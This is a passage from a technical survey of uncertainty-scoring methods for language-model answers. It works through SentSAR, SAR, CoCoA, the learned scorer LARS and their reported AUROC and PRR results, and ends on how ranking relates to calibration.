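$$\text{SentSAR}(x) = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln \Bigl( P(s_k \mid x) + \frac{1}{t} \sum_{j \neq k} g(s_k, s_j)\, P(s_j \mid x) \Bigr)$$

Here $g$ is the similarity model from TokenSAR. The probabilities are products of token probabilities, without length normalisation. The constant $t$, also called a temperature but unrelated to the sampling temperature, sets the weight of the agreement term.

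The earlier question about the capital of France shows the effect. The answers "Paris", "It's Paris" and "Lyon" have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Suppose that the two Paris answers have a similarity of 0.95 and that each has a similarity of 0.1 to "Lyon". With $t = 1$:

| Answer | Own probability | Added by the other answers | Sum | $-\ln$ of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.5 | 0.95 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.305 | 0.805 | 0.22 |
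| It's Paris | 0.3 | 0.95 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.495 | 0.795 | 0.23 |
| Lyon | 0.2 | 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.080 | 0.280 | 1.27 |

The average of the last column is 0.57. Without the agreement term it would be 1.17, which is the predictive entropy. The two Paris answers now have nearly the same score, although the model gave one a much higher probability than the other.

Duan and colleagues set $t$ to 0.001 instead of 1, which multiplies the agreement term by 1,000. The three sums become 305.5, 495.3 and 80.2, and the uncertainty score becomes −5.44. An entropy can't be negative, but the negative score is harmless here because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, and the factor of 1,000 lowers the score by nearly the same amount for every question.

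At this setting, an answer's own probability hardly affects its value. It supplies 0.5 of the 305.5 for "Paris", and leaving it out for all three answers would change the uncertainty score by less than 0.002. "It's Paris" now gets a higher value than "Paris" because its close neighbour is the more probable of the two. Even a similarity of 0.01, which a similarity model might give to two unrelated answers, adds ten times as much as the answer's own probability if the two answers are equally likely. SentSAR therefore measures agreement far more than confidence, although the probabilities still matter as weights on the neighbours.

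### Adding the token weights

Using raw products of token probabilities as weights makes agreement between long answers count for too little. If five samples agree completely and each has fifty tokens, each token with a probability of 0.9, then each answer has a probability of about 0.005, and the other four add only 0.02 to any one of them before the division by $t$. If five one-word answers all name different things, with a probability of 0.15 each and similarities of 0.1, the other four add 0.06. SentSAR therefore gives a higher uncertainty score to the question whose sampled answers agree.

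Full SAR avoids this by using the token-weighted score $\bar{P}$ from TokenSAR in place of the raw product:

$$\text{SAR}(x) = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln \Bigl( \bar{P}(s_k \mid x) + \frac{1}{t} \sum_{j \neq k} g(s_k, s_j)\, \bar{P}(s_j \mid x) \Bigr)$$

Each fifty-token answer now scores 0.9, whatever the weights are, and the other four add 3.6. The one-word answers still score 0.06, so the order is right.

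In the tests on four chat models, the average AUROC was 0.727 for SentSAR, 0.724 for SAR, 0.678 for TokenSAR and 0.653 for semantic entropy. SentSAR beat semantic entropy for every combination of model and dataset, by 0.043 to 0.115. This improvement is much larger than the one from token weights alone, and adding the weights to SentSAR gained nothing on average. SAR did slightly better than SentSAR on TriviaQA for three of the four models, and worse on SciQ for all four.

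SentSAR's lead over semantic entropy seems to come mainly from the agreement term. Answer length probably helped the raw product in these tests and may have helped SentSAR too. But SAR did almost as well as SentSAR, even though its token weights add up to one, which removes most of the advantage from length.

The choice of similarity measure also matters. A baseline that compares the samples by their words, without using probabilities, averaged 0.555. With OPT-13b on CoQA, SAR reached 0.753 with its usual similarity model and about 0.74 with two alternatives, while semantic entropy reached 0.725. Using OPT-13b itself to measure similarity lowered SAR's result to 0.733, which removed most of its lead over semantic entropy.

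Token weights did help on some older models. With OPT-30b on CoQA, TokenSAR and SentSAR each reached 0.723, semantic entropy reached 0.726, and TokenSAR and SentSAR combined reached 0.748. Results on medical exam questions were mixed. SAR beat semantic entropy by 0.032 and 0.047 for two models on one set of questions, but on another set the differences for three models were −0.001, 0.007 and 0.015.

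### One formula for semantic entropy and SAR

SAR and semantic entropy look different on paper, but they are close relatives. Vashurin and colleagues (2025), in *CoCoA*, treat them as members of one family, whose general formula averages over the samples the logarithm of a similarity-weighted sum of probabilities:

$$U(x) = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \ln \Bigl( \sum_{j=1}^{K} a_{kj}\, P(s_j \mid x) \Bigr)$$

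The weight $a_{kj}$ says how much the probability of answer $j$ counts towards answer $k$. An answer always counts fully towards itself, so $a_{kk} = 1$. The methods differ in the weights they use for two different answers, and some put a length-normalised or token-weighted score in place of $P$:

| Method | Weight for two different answers | Result in the Paris example |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | 0 | 1.17 |
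| Semantic entropy, averaged over samples | 1 if they share a group, otherwise 0 | 0.69 |
| SentSAR, with $t = 1$ | their similarity | 0.57 |

The semantic entropy in this table is a third version, and it falls between the plain average over groups (0.92) and the weighted sum (0.50). It averages over samples, so each meaning counts once for every sample that expresses it, and a stray answer doesn't get too much weight as it does in the plain average.

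SentSAR is lower than semantic entropy in this example almost entirely because of "Lyon". A similarity of 0.1 raises its sum from 0.20 to 0.28. This credit is in a sense a mistake, since the two answers name different cities, and it would not arise with hard groups. Soft similarity helps when answers partly overlap, but it also gives some credit to answers that are merely about the same subject.

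### Two objections to averaging over the samples

Vashurin and colleagues object to this family of methods partly because the formula adds up the probabilities of equivalent answers as if they measured belief in the fact, even though those probabilities are unstable.

In the Red Planet example, the one-word answer "Mars" had a score of 0.30 and the full sentence had a length-normalised score of 0.83. Suppose five samples all mean Mars. The sum inside the logarithm is 1.5 if all five are the one-word answer and 4.15 if all five are the full sentence. Wording alone can therefore change the uncertainty score by 1.02, even though the model's uncertainty about the planet is the same in both cases. That change is nearly two thirds of the 1.61 that complete disagreement among five answers adds.

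The other objection is that these methods, like all the entropies, measure uncertainty about the question, while a user wants to know about the particular answer on the screen. The difference matters little for many questions, because the answer shown is typical of the samples. It matters more when the answer is atypical, which can happen because programs usually generate it by greedy decoding, picking the most probable token at each step, but draw the samples at random.

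Greedy decoding can be much more accurate than random sampling. On GSM8k, a set of school mathematics problems, Llama 3.1 8B was right 55% of the time with greedy decoding and 23% of the time with random sampling at a temperature of 1. For Falcon 3 7B, the figures were 78% and 31%. An average over such samples describes answers much worse than the greedy answer the user sees.

Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026) do not accept the premise of this objection. In *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, they define uncertainty as a property of the question and treat scores for a particular answer as stand-ins for it. The disagreement is partly about what "uncertainty" means. An average over the samples is the natural measure for finding questions to which the model has no settled answer. But nearly all the tests ask for a prediction of whether one given answer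 is wrong, and a method that ignores that answer discards evidence.

Semantic Density, which Qiu and Miikkulainen proposed in 2024, is a soft version of grouping that scores a specific answer. It estimates how densely the model's probability is concentrated around that answer, giving more weight to sampled answers that are closer to it in meaning. "Paris" would be in a dense region and "Lyon" in a sparse one, so the two would get different scores on the same question. Agnimo and colleagues identify its use of continuous similarities as the contrast with semantic entropy. The method still relies on the probabilities of the sampled answers, so the objection about unstable probabilities also applies to it.

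### CoCoA

CoCoA (Confidence and Consistency-based Approaches) answers both objections with a simpler formula. It takes the uncertainty of the evaluated answer $s^*$, judged by its own token probabilities, and multiplies it by that answer's average dissimilarity to the samples:

$$\text{CoCoA}(s^* \mid x) = u(s^* \mid x) \cdot \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \bigl( 1 - g(s^*, s_k) \bigr)$$

The formula uses the probability of the evaluated answer but not of the sampled answers, so only that one probability can make the score worse. It makes $K$ comparisons, each between the evaluated answer and one sample, and does not compare the samples with each other.

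Vashurin and colleagues tested three choices for $u$. The first is the negative logarithm of the raw product. The second is the negative logarithm of the length-normalised score, which they call perplexity because the two give the same ranking. The third is mean token entropy, which is the entropy of the model's distribution over the whole vocabulary at each step, averaged over the answer.

In the Paris example, take the three answers as the samples and let each in turn be the evaluated answer. The raw product serves as the probability, and an answer has a similarity of 1 to its own copy among the samples:

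| Evaluated answer | Own uncertainty, $-\ln P$ | Average dissimilarity | CoCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.69 | (0 + 0.05 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.32 | 0.22 |
| It's Paris | 1.20 | (0.05 + 0 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Lyon | 1.61 | (0.9 + 0.9 + 0) / 3 = 0.60 | 0.97 |

"Lyon" now gets more than four times the uncertainty score of "Paris", whereas semantic entropy and SentSAR would give both the same score. But "It's Paris" also gets a higher score than "Paris", even though the two answers state the same fact and have the same dissimilarity. CoCoA reduces the problem of unstable probabilities but doesn't remove it, because the wording of the evaluated answer still affects $u$.

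Because CoCoA multiplies its two factors, its uncertainty score is high only when both are high. If all the samples match the evaluated answer perfectly, the score is zero, even if the model assigns a low probability to the answer's wording. This is appropriate when the model consistently gives a correct answer but can phrase it in many ways. However, CoCoA, like semantic entropy, also gives a low uncertainty score to a misconception that the model repeats in every sample.

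Vashurin and colleagues also tried adding the two factors, which worked less well. They attribute this to a sum underemphasising the interaction between confidence and consistency. Scale is probably another reason. The average dissimilarity can't exceed 1, while the negative log-probability of a fifty-token answer at 0.9 per token is 5.3, so the log-probability would dominate a sum. In a product, doubling every value of $u$ leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged.

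A further test addresses the second objection. When they replaced the dissimilarity between the evaluated answer and the samples with the average dissimilarity among all the answers, the results got worse. Both versions use the same samples and similarity model, so this is fairly direct evidence that centring the measure on the evaluated answer helps.

### The Bayes-risk argument

The later version of the paper derives CoCoA from minimum Bayes risk decoding, a method of choosing an answer that comes from machine translation. The program draws several candidate translations and picks the one with the lowest expected loss, on the assumption that the truth is itself a random draw from the model:

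$$R(s^* \mid x) = \mathbb{E}_{s \sim P(\cdot \mid x)} \bigl[ \ell(s^*, s) \bigr]$$

The loss $\ell(s^*, s)$ measures how bad it is to answer $s^*$ when $s$ is right. Vashurin and colleagues propose using the risk, which is the expected loss under the model's own distribution over answers, as the uncertainty score.

The choice of loss determines the method. If the loss is 0 when the two answers match word for word and 1 otherwise, the risk is $1 - P(s^* \mid x)$, so ranking by risk is the same as ranking by raw probability. If the loss is the dissimilarity $1 - g(s^*, s)$, the risk is the expected dissimilarity, which can be estimated by averaging over samples. Probability and agreement therefore both measure risk, the first under a strict loss and the second under a lenient one. CoCoA multiplies the lenient loss by $u(s^* \mid x)$. This factor doesn't depend on $s$, so it moves outside the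 expectation, and the risk becomes the product of $u(s^* \mid x)$ and the expected dissimilarity.

The argument does explain why the formula gives every sample equal weight. Sampling already draws likely answers more often than unlikely ones, so a plain average estimates the expectation. SAR also multiplies each sample by its probability, which counts that probability twice, much as token weights do inside semantic entropy. The plain average is right only if the samples come from the model's own distribution. The tests nearly met this condition, using a temperature of 1 but allowing only the 50 most probable tokens at each step.

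The case for the product itself is weaker. A loss normally describes how bad an error is, and it is hard to see why a wrong answer should be worse when the model gave it a low probability. The factor seems to have been included to produce the desired formula. Vashurin and colleagues make no formal theoretical claims for it, and the main support for multiplying is that it performed better than adding. The framework also uses the model's distribution in place of the truth, so an answer can have a low Bayes risk and still be wrong.

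### Results by task

Vashurin and colleagues tested the base versions (without chat training) of Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Falcon 3 7B on four question-answering datasets, two for translation into English and one for summarisation. They measured PRR only up to a rejection rate of 50%, because they reasoned that a system which rejects more than half its answers is of little use. Their figures are therefore not comparable with PRRs measured over the whole curve.

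For answers from greedy decoding, the averages over the three models, computed from the published scores, are:

| Uncertainty score | Question answering | Translation | Summarisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.406 | 0.339 | 0.068 |
| SAR | 0.452 | 0.449 | 0.105 |
| Average dissimilarity alone | 0.467 | 0.410 | 0.100 |
| Raw product, evaluated answer only | 0.453 | 0.379 | 0.272 |
| Perplexity, evaluated answer only | 0.420 | 0.421 | 0.243 |
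| CoCoA with the raw product | 0.490 | 0.507 | 0.322 |
| CoCoA with perplexity | 0.490 | 0.487 | 0.301 |

CoCoA with the raw product beat every method outside the CoCoA family for all three models on all three tasks. It improved on the better of its two factors by a modest 0.023 for question answering and by 0.097 for translation. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* (2025), an outside comparison that includes CoCoA, describes it as a strong upper bound on what combining all the available signals can achieve, but one that may require too much computation where speed is critical. "Upper bound" overstates the result, since nothing rules out a better combination.

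The two rows that use no samples are more surprising. The raw product of the evaluated answer's token probabilities beat semantic entropy in all nine combinations of model and task. In the tests by Bakman and colleagues, by contrast, semantic entropy beat single-answer scores every time. The mix of tasks may explain part of the difference. Bakman and colleagues used short factual questions, whereas two of the four question-answering datasets here are MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and GSM8k, a set of mathematics problems. When the answer is one letter, the probability of that letter already provides most of the information that repeated sampling could. Solutions to mathematics problems run to several sentences and are hard to group by entailment.

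In summarisation, agreement was nearly useless for Llama and Mistral, where average dissimilarity alone reached 0.024 and 0.051, against 0.226 with Falcon. The likely cause is the poor quality of their samples. On an automatic measure of how well a summary matches its source, a random sample from Llama scored 0.61 and the greedy summary 0.85. The scores for Mistral were 0.58 and 0.80, while the gap for Falcon was about half as wide, at 0.73 and 0.84. A good summary will differ from bad samples, so the difference doesn't indicate its quality. The results fit this explanation, but three models are too few to establish it. CoCoA still improved on the raw product for all three models, even where the agreement signal was weak.

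How well each method does also depends on which answer the user sees. Besides greedy answers, Vashurin and colleagues evaluated the most probable of the samples and the sample most similar to the rest, which is the choice that minimum Bayes risk decoding makes. For question answering with Llama, the PRRs were:

| Evaluated answer | Semantic entropy | SAR | Perplexity | Average dissimilarity | CoCoA with perplexity |
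|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer | 0.356 | 0.414 | 0.381 | 0.437 | 0.454 |
| Most probable sample | 0.396 | 0.478 | 0.532 | 0.535 | 0.571 |
| Sample most similar to the rest | 0.443 | 0.509 | 0.408 | 0.504 | 0.532 |

In the middle row, the perplexity of one answer beats semantic entropy by 0.136. The lead shrinks to 0.025 for greedy answers, and semantic entropy does better when the evaluated answer is the sample most similar to the rest. The order also reverses in that case for Mistral and Falcon.

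The reversal makes sense given the second objection. The sample most similar to the rest is typical by construction, so a measure that describes all the samples also describes that one fairly well. SAR and semantic entropy both do best in that row.

The high figure for perplexity in the middle row may partly reflect an oddity of the mathematics problems. The most probable sample from Llama was right only 26% of the time on GSM8k, less than half as often as the greedy answer. Choosing by the raw product favours short answers, and a short answer to a mathematics problem often skips the working. Such answers are probably easy to detect with perplexity, because the model has to guess the final number, but hard to detect with the raw product, because they were selected for scoring well on it. Consistent with this, the raw product reached a PRR of only 0.395 in this setting, and CoCoA with the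 raw product reached 0.484, below perplexity alone. The choice of $u$ can therefore matter more than the agreement term.

The choice of similarity model also affects how well the score works. For CoCoA with perplexity on Llama, the PRR for translation from French was 0.444 with the standard similarity model, 0.408 with simple word overlap and 0.354 with an NLI model. Word overlap probably beats NLI here because competing translations of one sentence nearly all mean roughly the same, so an entailment test can barely tell them apart. For summaries, AlignScore, a model trained to judge whether one text supports another, raised the PRR from 0.380 to 0.422. But AlignScore also measures summary quality in these tests, so some of that gain is an artefact if it makes the same mistakes in both roles.

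Vashurin and colleagues report their scores without error bars because repeating the experiments would have taken too much computation. They argue that three models and seven datasets amount to 21 separate runs. This reasonably supports the general pattern that CoCoA nearly always improves on the probability score it starts from. It is weaker support for the ranking of the CoCoA variants, whose scores often differ by 0.01 or less.

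A general similarity model can also fail when a single detail decides whether an answer is right. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may differ only in the last number, and the model may rate them as nearly identical. Every method with $g$ in its formula then counts the two solutions as agreeing, even though their answers differ.

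## Can the scoring function be learned from labelled answers?

Length-normalised scoring, MARS, TokenSAR, SAR and CoCoA are hand-designed formulas. Yaldiz and colleagues (2024; conference version 2025) instead trained a small neural network to score answers. Their method, LARS (Learnable Response Scoring), takes a question, an answer and the answer's token probabilities, and learns how to combine them from answers labelled right or wrong.

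### What token weights can't correct

A weighted average misses the doubt that "might" expresses about "Burj Khalifa". Yaldiz and colleagues add that the same answer could end "with its lovely sight", an opinion whose probability has no bearing on whether the answer names the right building. They also object that the uncertainty score depends on how the designers choose to normalise the weights.

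Biased probabilities are a harder problem for these formulas. Llama2-7b-chat, for example, gave higher probabilities to dates than to people's names, and Yaldiz and colleagues saw similar differences for other types of answer. No choice of weights can remove this bias from a one-token answer, because its score is just the token's probability.

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time whether the answer is a date or a person, but typically gives dates a probability of 0.9 and people 0.8. A system that rejects answers scoring below 0.85 would accept most dates and reject most people, although both are equally reliable. To correct this, the scoring function has to take the type of answer into account. Part of the bias may come from the way people write dates. The first digit of a year is nearly always 1, so a model that writes years digit by digit gives the first token a probability near 1 even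 when the date is wrong.

MARS relies on auxiliary models built mainly for English. It also splits answers into phrases, which may not work for languages with a very different word structure.

### How LARS works

Each training example consists of a question, an answer, the answer's token probabilities and a right-or-wrong label. Yaldiz and colleagues took about 13,000 questions from TriviaQA's training set and had the language model answer each one six times, including its most likely answer, which gave about 60,000 distinct question-answer pairs. GPT-3.5-turbo labelled each answer by comparing it with the reference answer, and its labels matched a human evaluator's 96% of the time. They did the same for Natural Questions and also used the roughly 8,000 training problems of GSM8K. They call this data a calibration set, but it is ordinary training data.

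The network is RoBERTa-base, an existing 125-million-parameter text model, with an added layer that outputs a single number. RoBERTa represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers, so LARS converts each probability into a vector of the same length. It divides the range from 0 to 1 into $k$ parts, with boundaries at the quantiles of the probabilities in the training data, so that each part contains about the same number of tokens. Eight parts generally worked best, which gives the vector eight blocks of 96 positions, one for each part. If a probability falls in the third part, LARS sets positions 193 to 288 to 1 and the rest to 0, then scales the vector to match the magnitude of RoBERTa's token vectors.

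This encoding loses some detail because it represents all probabilities in the same part identically. With many more parts, though, the network may overfit to small differences. The vectors for different parts share no positions, so the network can learn a separate meaning for each part and doesn't have to treat a higher probability as better in every context.

The input is the question followed by the answer, with each answer token's probability vector placed right after the token. RoBERTa processes the whole sequence together, so it can relate "might" to the name after it, or treat a probability of 0.9 differently for a year than for a surname.

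The output $o$ can be any number, and the logistic function $\sigma(o) = 1/(1+e^{-o})$ turns it into a value between 0 and 1. With a label $g$ of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, training minimises the binary cross-entropy:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\bigl[\, g \ln \sigma(o) + (1-g) \ln\bigl(1-\sigma(o)\bigr) \bigr]$$

An output of 2 corresponds to a value of 0.88. The loss is then 0.13 if the answer is right and 2.13 if it is wrong, so it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. This loss is the negative log-likelihood, which is a proper scoring rule. Unlike the hand-made formulas, LARS is therefore trained towards the true probability that an answer is right, at least on questions like those in the training set. Yaldiz and colleagues measured only how well LARS ranks answers.

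### Results on familiar questions

Yaldiz and colleagues tested LARS on the same five chat models they had used to re-test MARS and TokenSAR. They again used five samples for the entropies and labels from GPT-3.5-turbo. The table gives the average AUROC over the models, computed from the published scores. "Hand-made" means the best of length-normalised scoring, MARS and TokenSAR for each model.

| Test dataset | One answer: hand-made | One answer: LARS | Semantic entropy: hand-made | Semantic entropy: LARS |
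|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.743 | 0.846 | 0.802 | 0.851 |
| Natural Questions | 0.684 | 0.788 | 0.730 | 0.782 |
| GSM8K | 0.626 | 0.742 | 0.585 | 0.686 |
| WebQA | 0.647 | 0.703 | 0.668 | 0.700 |

For the first three datasets, LARS was trained on other questions from the same collection. Its gain for a single answer was about 0.10 on each, much larger than the gain from token weights. On TriviaQA and Natural Questions, LARS with one answer also beat semantic entropy with hand-made scores for all five models. It also beat a classifier trained on the language model's internal activations. For Llama2-7b on TriviaQA, LARS reached 0.851 and the classifier reached 0.741.

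Both the text and the language model's probabilities contribute to this result. In the same setting, a network given only the question and the answer reached an AUROC of 0.750, nearly the same as MARS (0.751). Presumably it learned which kinds of question and answer tend to involve errors, and perhaps some of the facts. A simpler network given only the probabilities reached 0.721. Leaving out only the question lowered the AUROC relatively little, to 0.832.

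Probabilities alone may have given a weak result partly because LARS uses only one per token, that of the token the model chose. A token chosen with probability 0.4 may have had one strong alternative at 0.5 or hundreds of weak ones, and LARS receives the same number in both cases. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) instead feeds the 20 highest log-probabilities at each step to a network of 5 million parameters, which matched or beat a text-based detector about thirty times its size. Comparison with a text classifier trained on the same data showed that the advantage came from the log-probabilities themselves. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (Moslonka and Garnier, 2025) presents a similar method designed for commercial services, which typically reveal only the top few probabilities. Its learned scorer uses ten per token from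 a single generation.

LARS also did well outside English after Yaldiz and colleagues retrained it on labelled answers that Llama3-8b gave to translated TriviaQA questions in each language. When scoring a single answer, it had an AUROC of 0.831 in Turkish, 0.843 in German and 0.852 in Spanish. TokenSAR, the best hand-made function in all three languages, had 0.747, 0.779 and 0.761. RoBERTa was pre-trained in English, so the labelled answers seem to have made up for much of its not having been pre-trained in the other languages.

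### Do extra samples still help?

LARS did about as well with one answer as with several, which is the most important result for reducing compute. For Llama2-7b on TriviaQA, its AUROC was 0.851 with one answer and 0.849 inside semantic entropy, so the five extra generations did not improve it. With length-normalised scoring, moving from one answer to semantic entropy had raised AUROC for this model by about 0.10.

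Across five models and four datasets, LARS did better with one answer than with sampling in 14 of 20 comparisons. The largest gain from sampling was 0.020, for Llama2-13b on TriviaQA. Five of the 14 comparisons that favoured one answer were on GSM8K, where grouping answers by meaning works badly and sampling usually hurt length-normalised scoring too. On the other three datasets, one answer did better in 9 of 15 comparisons, but the average differences were below 0.01, which is best read as a tie. One answer was also better in the three extra languages, by 0.019 to 0.032.

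A likely reason is that LARS already has most of the information the samples supply. Adding semantic entropy, which is computed from the samples, raised the AUROC from 0.750 to 0.817 when the network received only the text and from 0.721 to 0.799 when it received only the probabilities, but there was no gain when it received both.

*Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar tie for a different score, a statistical test on the token entropies from a single pass. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, the test's performance was statistically indistinguishable from that of methods that use several samples. This suggests that the tie is not specific to LARS, though it doesn't prove that the methods are equally good.

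The LARS comparison is also less conclusive about sampling in general than it looks. Yaldiz and colleagues used the plain-average form of semantic entropy, which may not make the best use of the samples. On WebQA, SentSAR did raise the AUROC of LARS for all five models, by 0.011 on average and 0.016 at most, though this is a small gain for five generations.

In a better test, training would determine how much weight the samples get. In their 2025 comparison of 19 methods, Bakman and colleagues came close to this by fitting a linear model to all 19 scores, including LARS and many sampling-based ones, using 100 labelled answers. For Llama-3-8B, PRR rose from 0.78 for the best single method to 0.82 on TriviaQA, and from 0.72 to 0.75 on GSM8K. The other methods therefore contributed to the result, but some of them use internal activations or ask the model about its own answer, so the gain can't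 be attributed to sampling alone.

### Unfamiliar questions

Much of LARS's lead comes from training on questions like those in the test. When it was trained only on TriviaQA and Natural Questions and tested on WebQA, its average gain for a single answer was 0.056, compared with 0.10 when the training and test questions were similar. Its single-answer lead over SentSAR with hand-made scores also shrank on WebQA, to an average of 0.014.

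A more revealing test uses TriviaQA questions but trains LARS on Natural Questions alone. Both datasets consist of short factual questions, so this is a mild change. The AUROCs for the four models in that test were:

| Method on TriviaQA | Llama2-7b | Llama3-8b | Mistral-7b | Gemma-7b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy, best hand-made score | 0.797 | 0.839 | 0.813 | 0.753 |
| LARS trained on TriviaQA, one answer | 0.851 | 0.872 | 0.844 | 0.819 |
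| LARS trained on Natural Questions, one answer | 0.778 | 0.824 | 0.789 | 0.768 |
| LARS trained on Natural Questions, in semantic entropy | 0.818 | 0.852 | 0.835 | 0.797 |

When LARS was trained on Natural Questions and tested on TriviaQA, its performance with one answer fell below that of ordinary semantic entropy for three of the four models, and extra samples raised its AUROC by 0.036 on average. When it was trained on TriviaQA and tested on Natural Questions, extra samples added only 0.011, and LARS with one answer stayed ahead of semantic entropy. Still, the finding that sampling adds nothing is most reliable when a system's questions resemble those in the labelled set.

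Moving from trivia to school mathematics is a much bigger change, and most of what LARS learns about trivia is of little use there and can even do harm. For Llama2-7b on GSM8K, single-answer LARS reached an AUROC of 0.720 when trained on GSM8K and 0.603 when trained on the two trivia datasets. TokenSAR, which needs no labelled answers, reached 0.579. For Llama3-8b, the same change of training data lowered the AUROC from 0.836 to 0.684, below TokenSAR at 0.719 and about level with length-normalised scoring at 0.686.

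*Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses agreement between answers in place of correctness labels. One version predicts that agreement from token probabilities. When it was transferred between areas of mathematics, its confidences were worse than the raw token probabilities. Another version, with a learned first stage, did better. The paper suggests that the relation between token probability and agreement changes from one dataset to another.

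Changing the language model between training and testing affects LARS less than changing the questions. Yaldiz and colleagues trained LARS on answers from one of Llama2-7b, Llama3-8b and Mistral-7b and tested it on answers from another. Its AUROC for a single answer on TriviaQA averaged 0.840, compared with 0.861 when the same model was used for training and testing. With every mismatched pair of models, LARS still beat the best hand-made function for a single answer.

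Cut-offs also become unreliable when the type of question changes. Bakman and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA. When the cut-offs were set on other TriviaQA questions, the share of errors that LARS caught missed its target by 4.8 percentage points on average. When they were set on GSM8K, it missed by 28.9 points, the largest error of any method they tested on that model, while length-normalised scoring missed by 4.9. A user who sets a cut-off on a different kind of question could therefore do worse with LARS than with this simpler formula.

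LARS showed the same strengths and weaknesses in an outside test in a new setting. *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Binz, Soudani and Hasibi, 2026) studied two models that answer questions about a photograph using a retrieved Wikipedia passage, across two datasets and three retrieval programs. As published, LARS averaged an AUROC of 0.730, compared with 0.752 for predictive entropy with ten samples. After retraining on 15,000 questions from the relevant dataset, LARS reached 0.843 using a single answer.

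Binz and colleagues then tested each retrained network on the other dataset. The average over the twelve combinations, computed from their published scores, was 0.709, slightly worse than LARS without retraining. Using a retrained network with the other model, on the same dataset, gave a better average of 0.778.

Their own method, LeMUQ, extends LARS by giving the network information on how the answer's probabilities change when parts of the input are removed. The model recomputes the answer's probability without the photograph, without the passage, and without either. For example, if the probability of "Canary Islands" hardly changes without the photograph, the model may not have relied on it. LeMUQ requires three more passes over an existing answer but no further generations. It averaged 0.880 on familiar data and about 0.767 on the other dataset, where its lead over predictive entropy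 was small.

### The price of learning

Labelling answers is the main extra work that a learned scoring function requires compared with a hand-made one. For one model and one dataset, Yaldiz and colleagues needed about 30 GPU-hours to label the answers and 4 to train the network. A much smaller labelled set may be enough, since LARS beat the best hand-made function on TriviaQA with 1,000 labelled questions.

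A language model without reference answers can also supply the labels, with some loss of accuracy. When Llama3-70b judged Llama3-8b's answers, its verdicts had an AUROC of 0.746. LARS trained on those verdicts reached 0.837 on a single answer, about the same as semantic entropy with hand-made scores. Llama3-8b's verdicts on its own answers reached only 0.635, but training on them still gave 0.809. The label errors are presumably irregular enough for the network to average many of them out.

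Simpler learned methods can work with fewer labels. *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps* (2025), which tests questions about a supplied text, fits its supervised methods on 256 labelled examples and also tries 128 and 64. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) feeds existing uncertainty scores into a model that estimates the probability that an answer is correct. Such a model has far less to learn than LARS, which must learn to recognise signs of a wrong answer from raw tokens and probabilities. But a model that is too flexible can still fail on a small labelled set. In the tests by Bakman and colleagues, a decision tree fitted to 100 labelled answers had a PRR of only 0.46 on TriviaQA with Llama-3-8B, far below the best of the scores it combined.

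Long answers are a problem because RoBERTa-base accepts at most 512 tokens. Each answer token needs a second position for its probability, so an answer of about 250 tokens fills the input even when the question is short. Yaldiz and colleagues note that longer answers may require pre-training a similar model with a larger input. In their tests, they asked for one-sentence answers to the factual questions, which fit well within the limit.

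LARS is also harder to inspect. With MARS or TokenSAR, a user can list the weights and see which token lowered the score. LARS gives only the final number, so a low score could mean that the language model assigned a name low probability, or that the LARS network associates questions of that kind with mistakes. Yaldiz and colleagues warn that LARS may also pick up biases about gender, ethnicity or age from its training data.

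## Do the gains hold up in later tests, and do they amount to calibration?

Nearly all the results for MARS, SAR, CoCoA and LARS so far are AUROCs or PRRs, which depend only on the order of the scores and so don't measure calibration. Suppose a model answers three questions, the first two correctly and the third wrongly. One method gives the answers confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, and another gives them 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Both methods rank the wrong answer last, so both have an AUROC of 1. But the model is right two times in three, while the average confidence is 0.8 under the first method and 0.2 under the second. A user who accepts answers with a confidence of at least 0.5 would accept all three under the first method and none under the second.

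The MARS paper offers an argument that connects ranking with calibration.

### Why MARS can drop the normalising constant

Bakman and colleagues treat a language model as a classifier whose classes are the meanings of its answers. Length-normalised scores don't add up to one, so they divide each score by a total to get a probability:

$$P(s, x) = \frac{\tilde{P}(s \mid x)}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_{x'} \sum_{s'} \tilde{P}(s' \mid x')$$

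$Z$ sums over every possible answer to every possible question, so it is constant. The negative logarithm of the probability is $-\ln \tilde{P}(s \mid x) + \ln Z$. Leaving out $Z$ therefore shifts every uncertainty score by the same amount and does not change their ranking. The same holds when MARS replaces the length-normalised score.

This is valid for AUROC and PRR, but the resulting probabilities aren't calibrated. The probabilities of all answers to all questions sum to one, so even an answer that is certainly right gets a probability close to zero. (If answers can be of any length, $Z$ is infinite, because the number of possible answers grows with length and their normalised scores don't shrink to compensate.) Only the ranking condition that Bakman and colleagues call "well calibrated" still holds.

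The argument would also fail if each question had its own total. Suppose one answer scores 0.8 and the scores of all possible answers to its question add up to 2. An answer to another question scores 0.6, and the scores there add up to 1. Dividing each score by its question's total gives 0.4 and 0.6, which reverses the ranking. The weighted version of semantic entropy divides within each question, so its totals can't be ignored.

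### Turning a score into a confidence

The simplest way to get a number between 0 and 1 is to rescale the scores. *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, by researchers at LMU Munich, the reinsurer Munich Re and the University of Maryland, does this with the formula:

$$C = 1 - \frac{\min(U, q) - U_{\min}}{q - U_{\min}}$$

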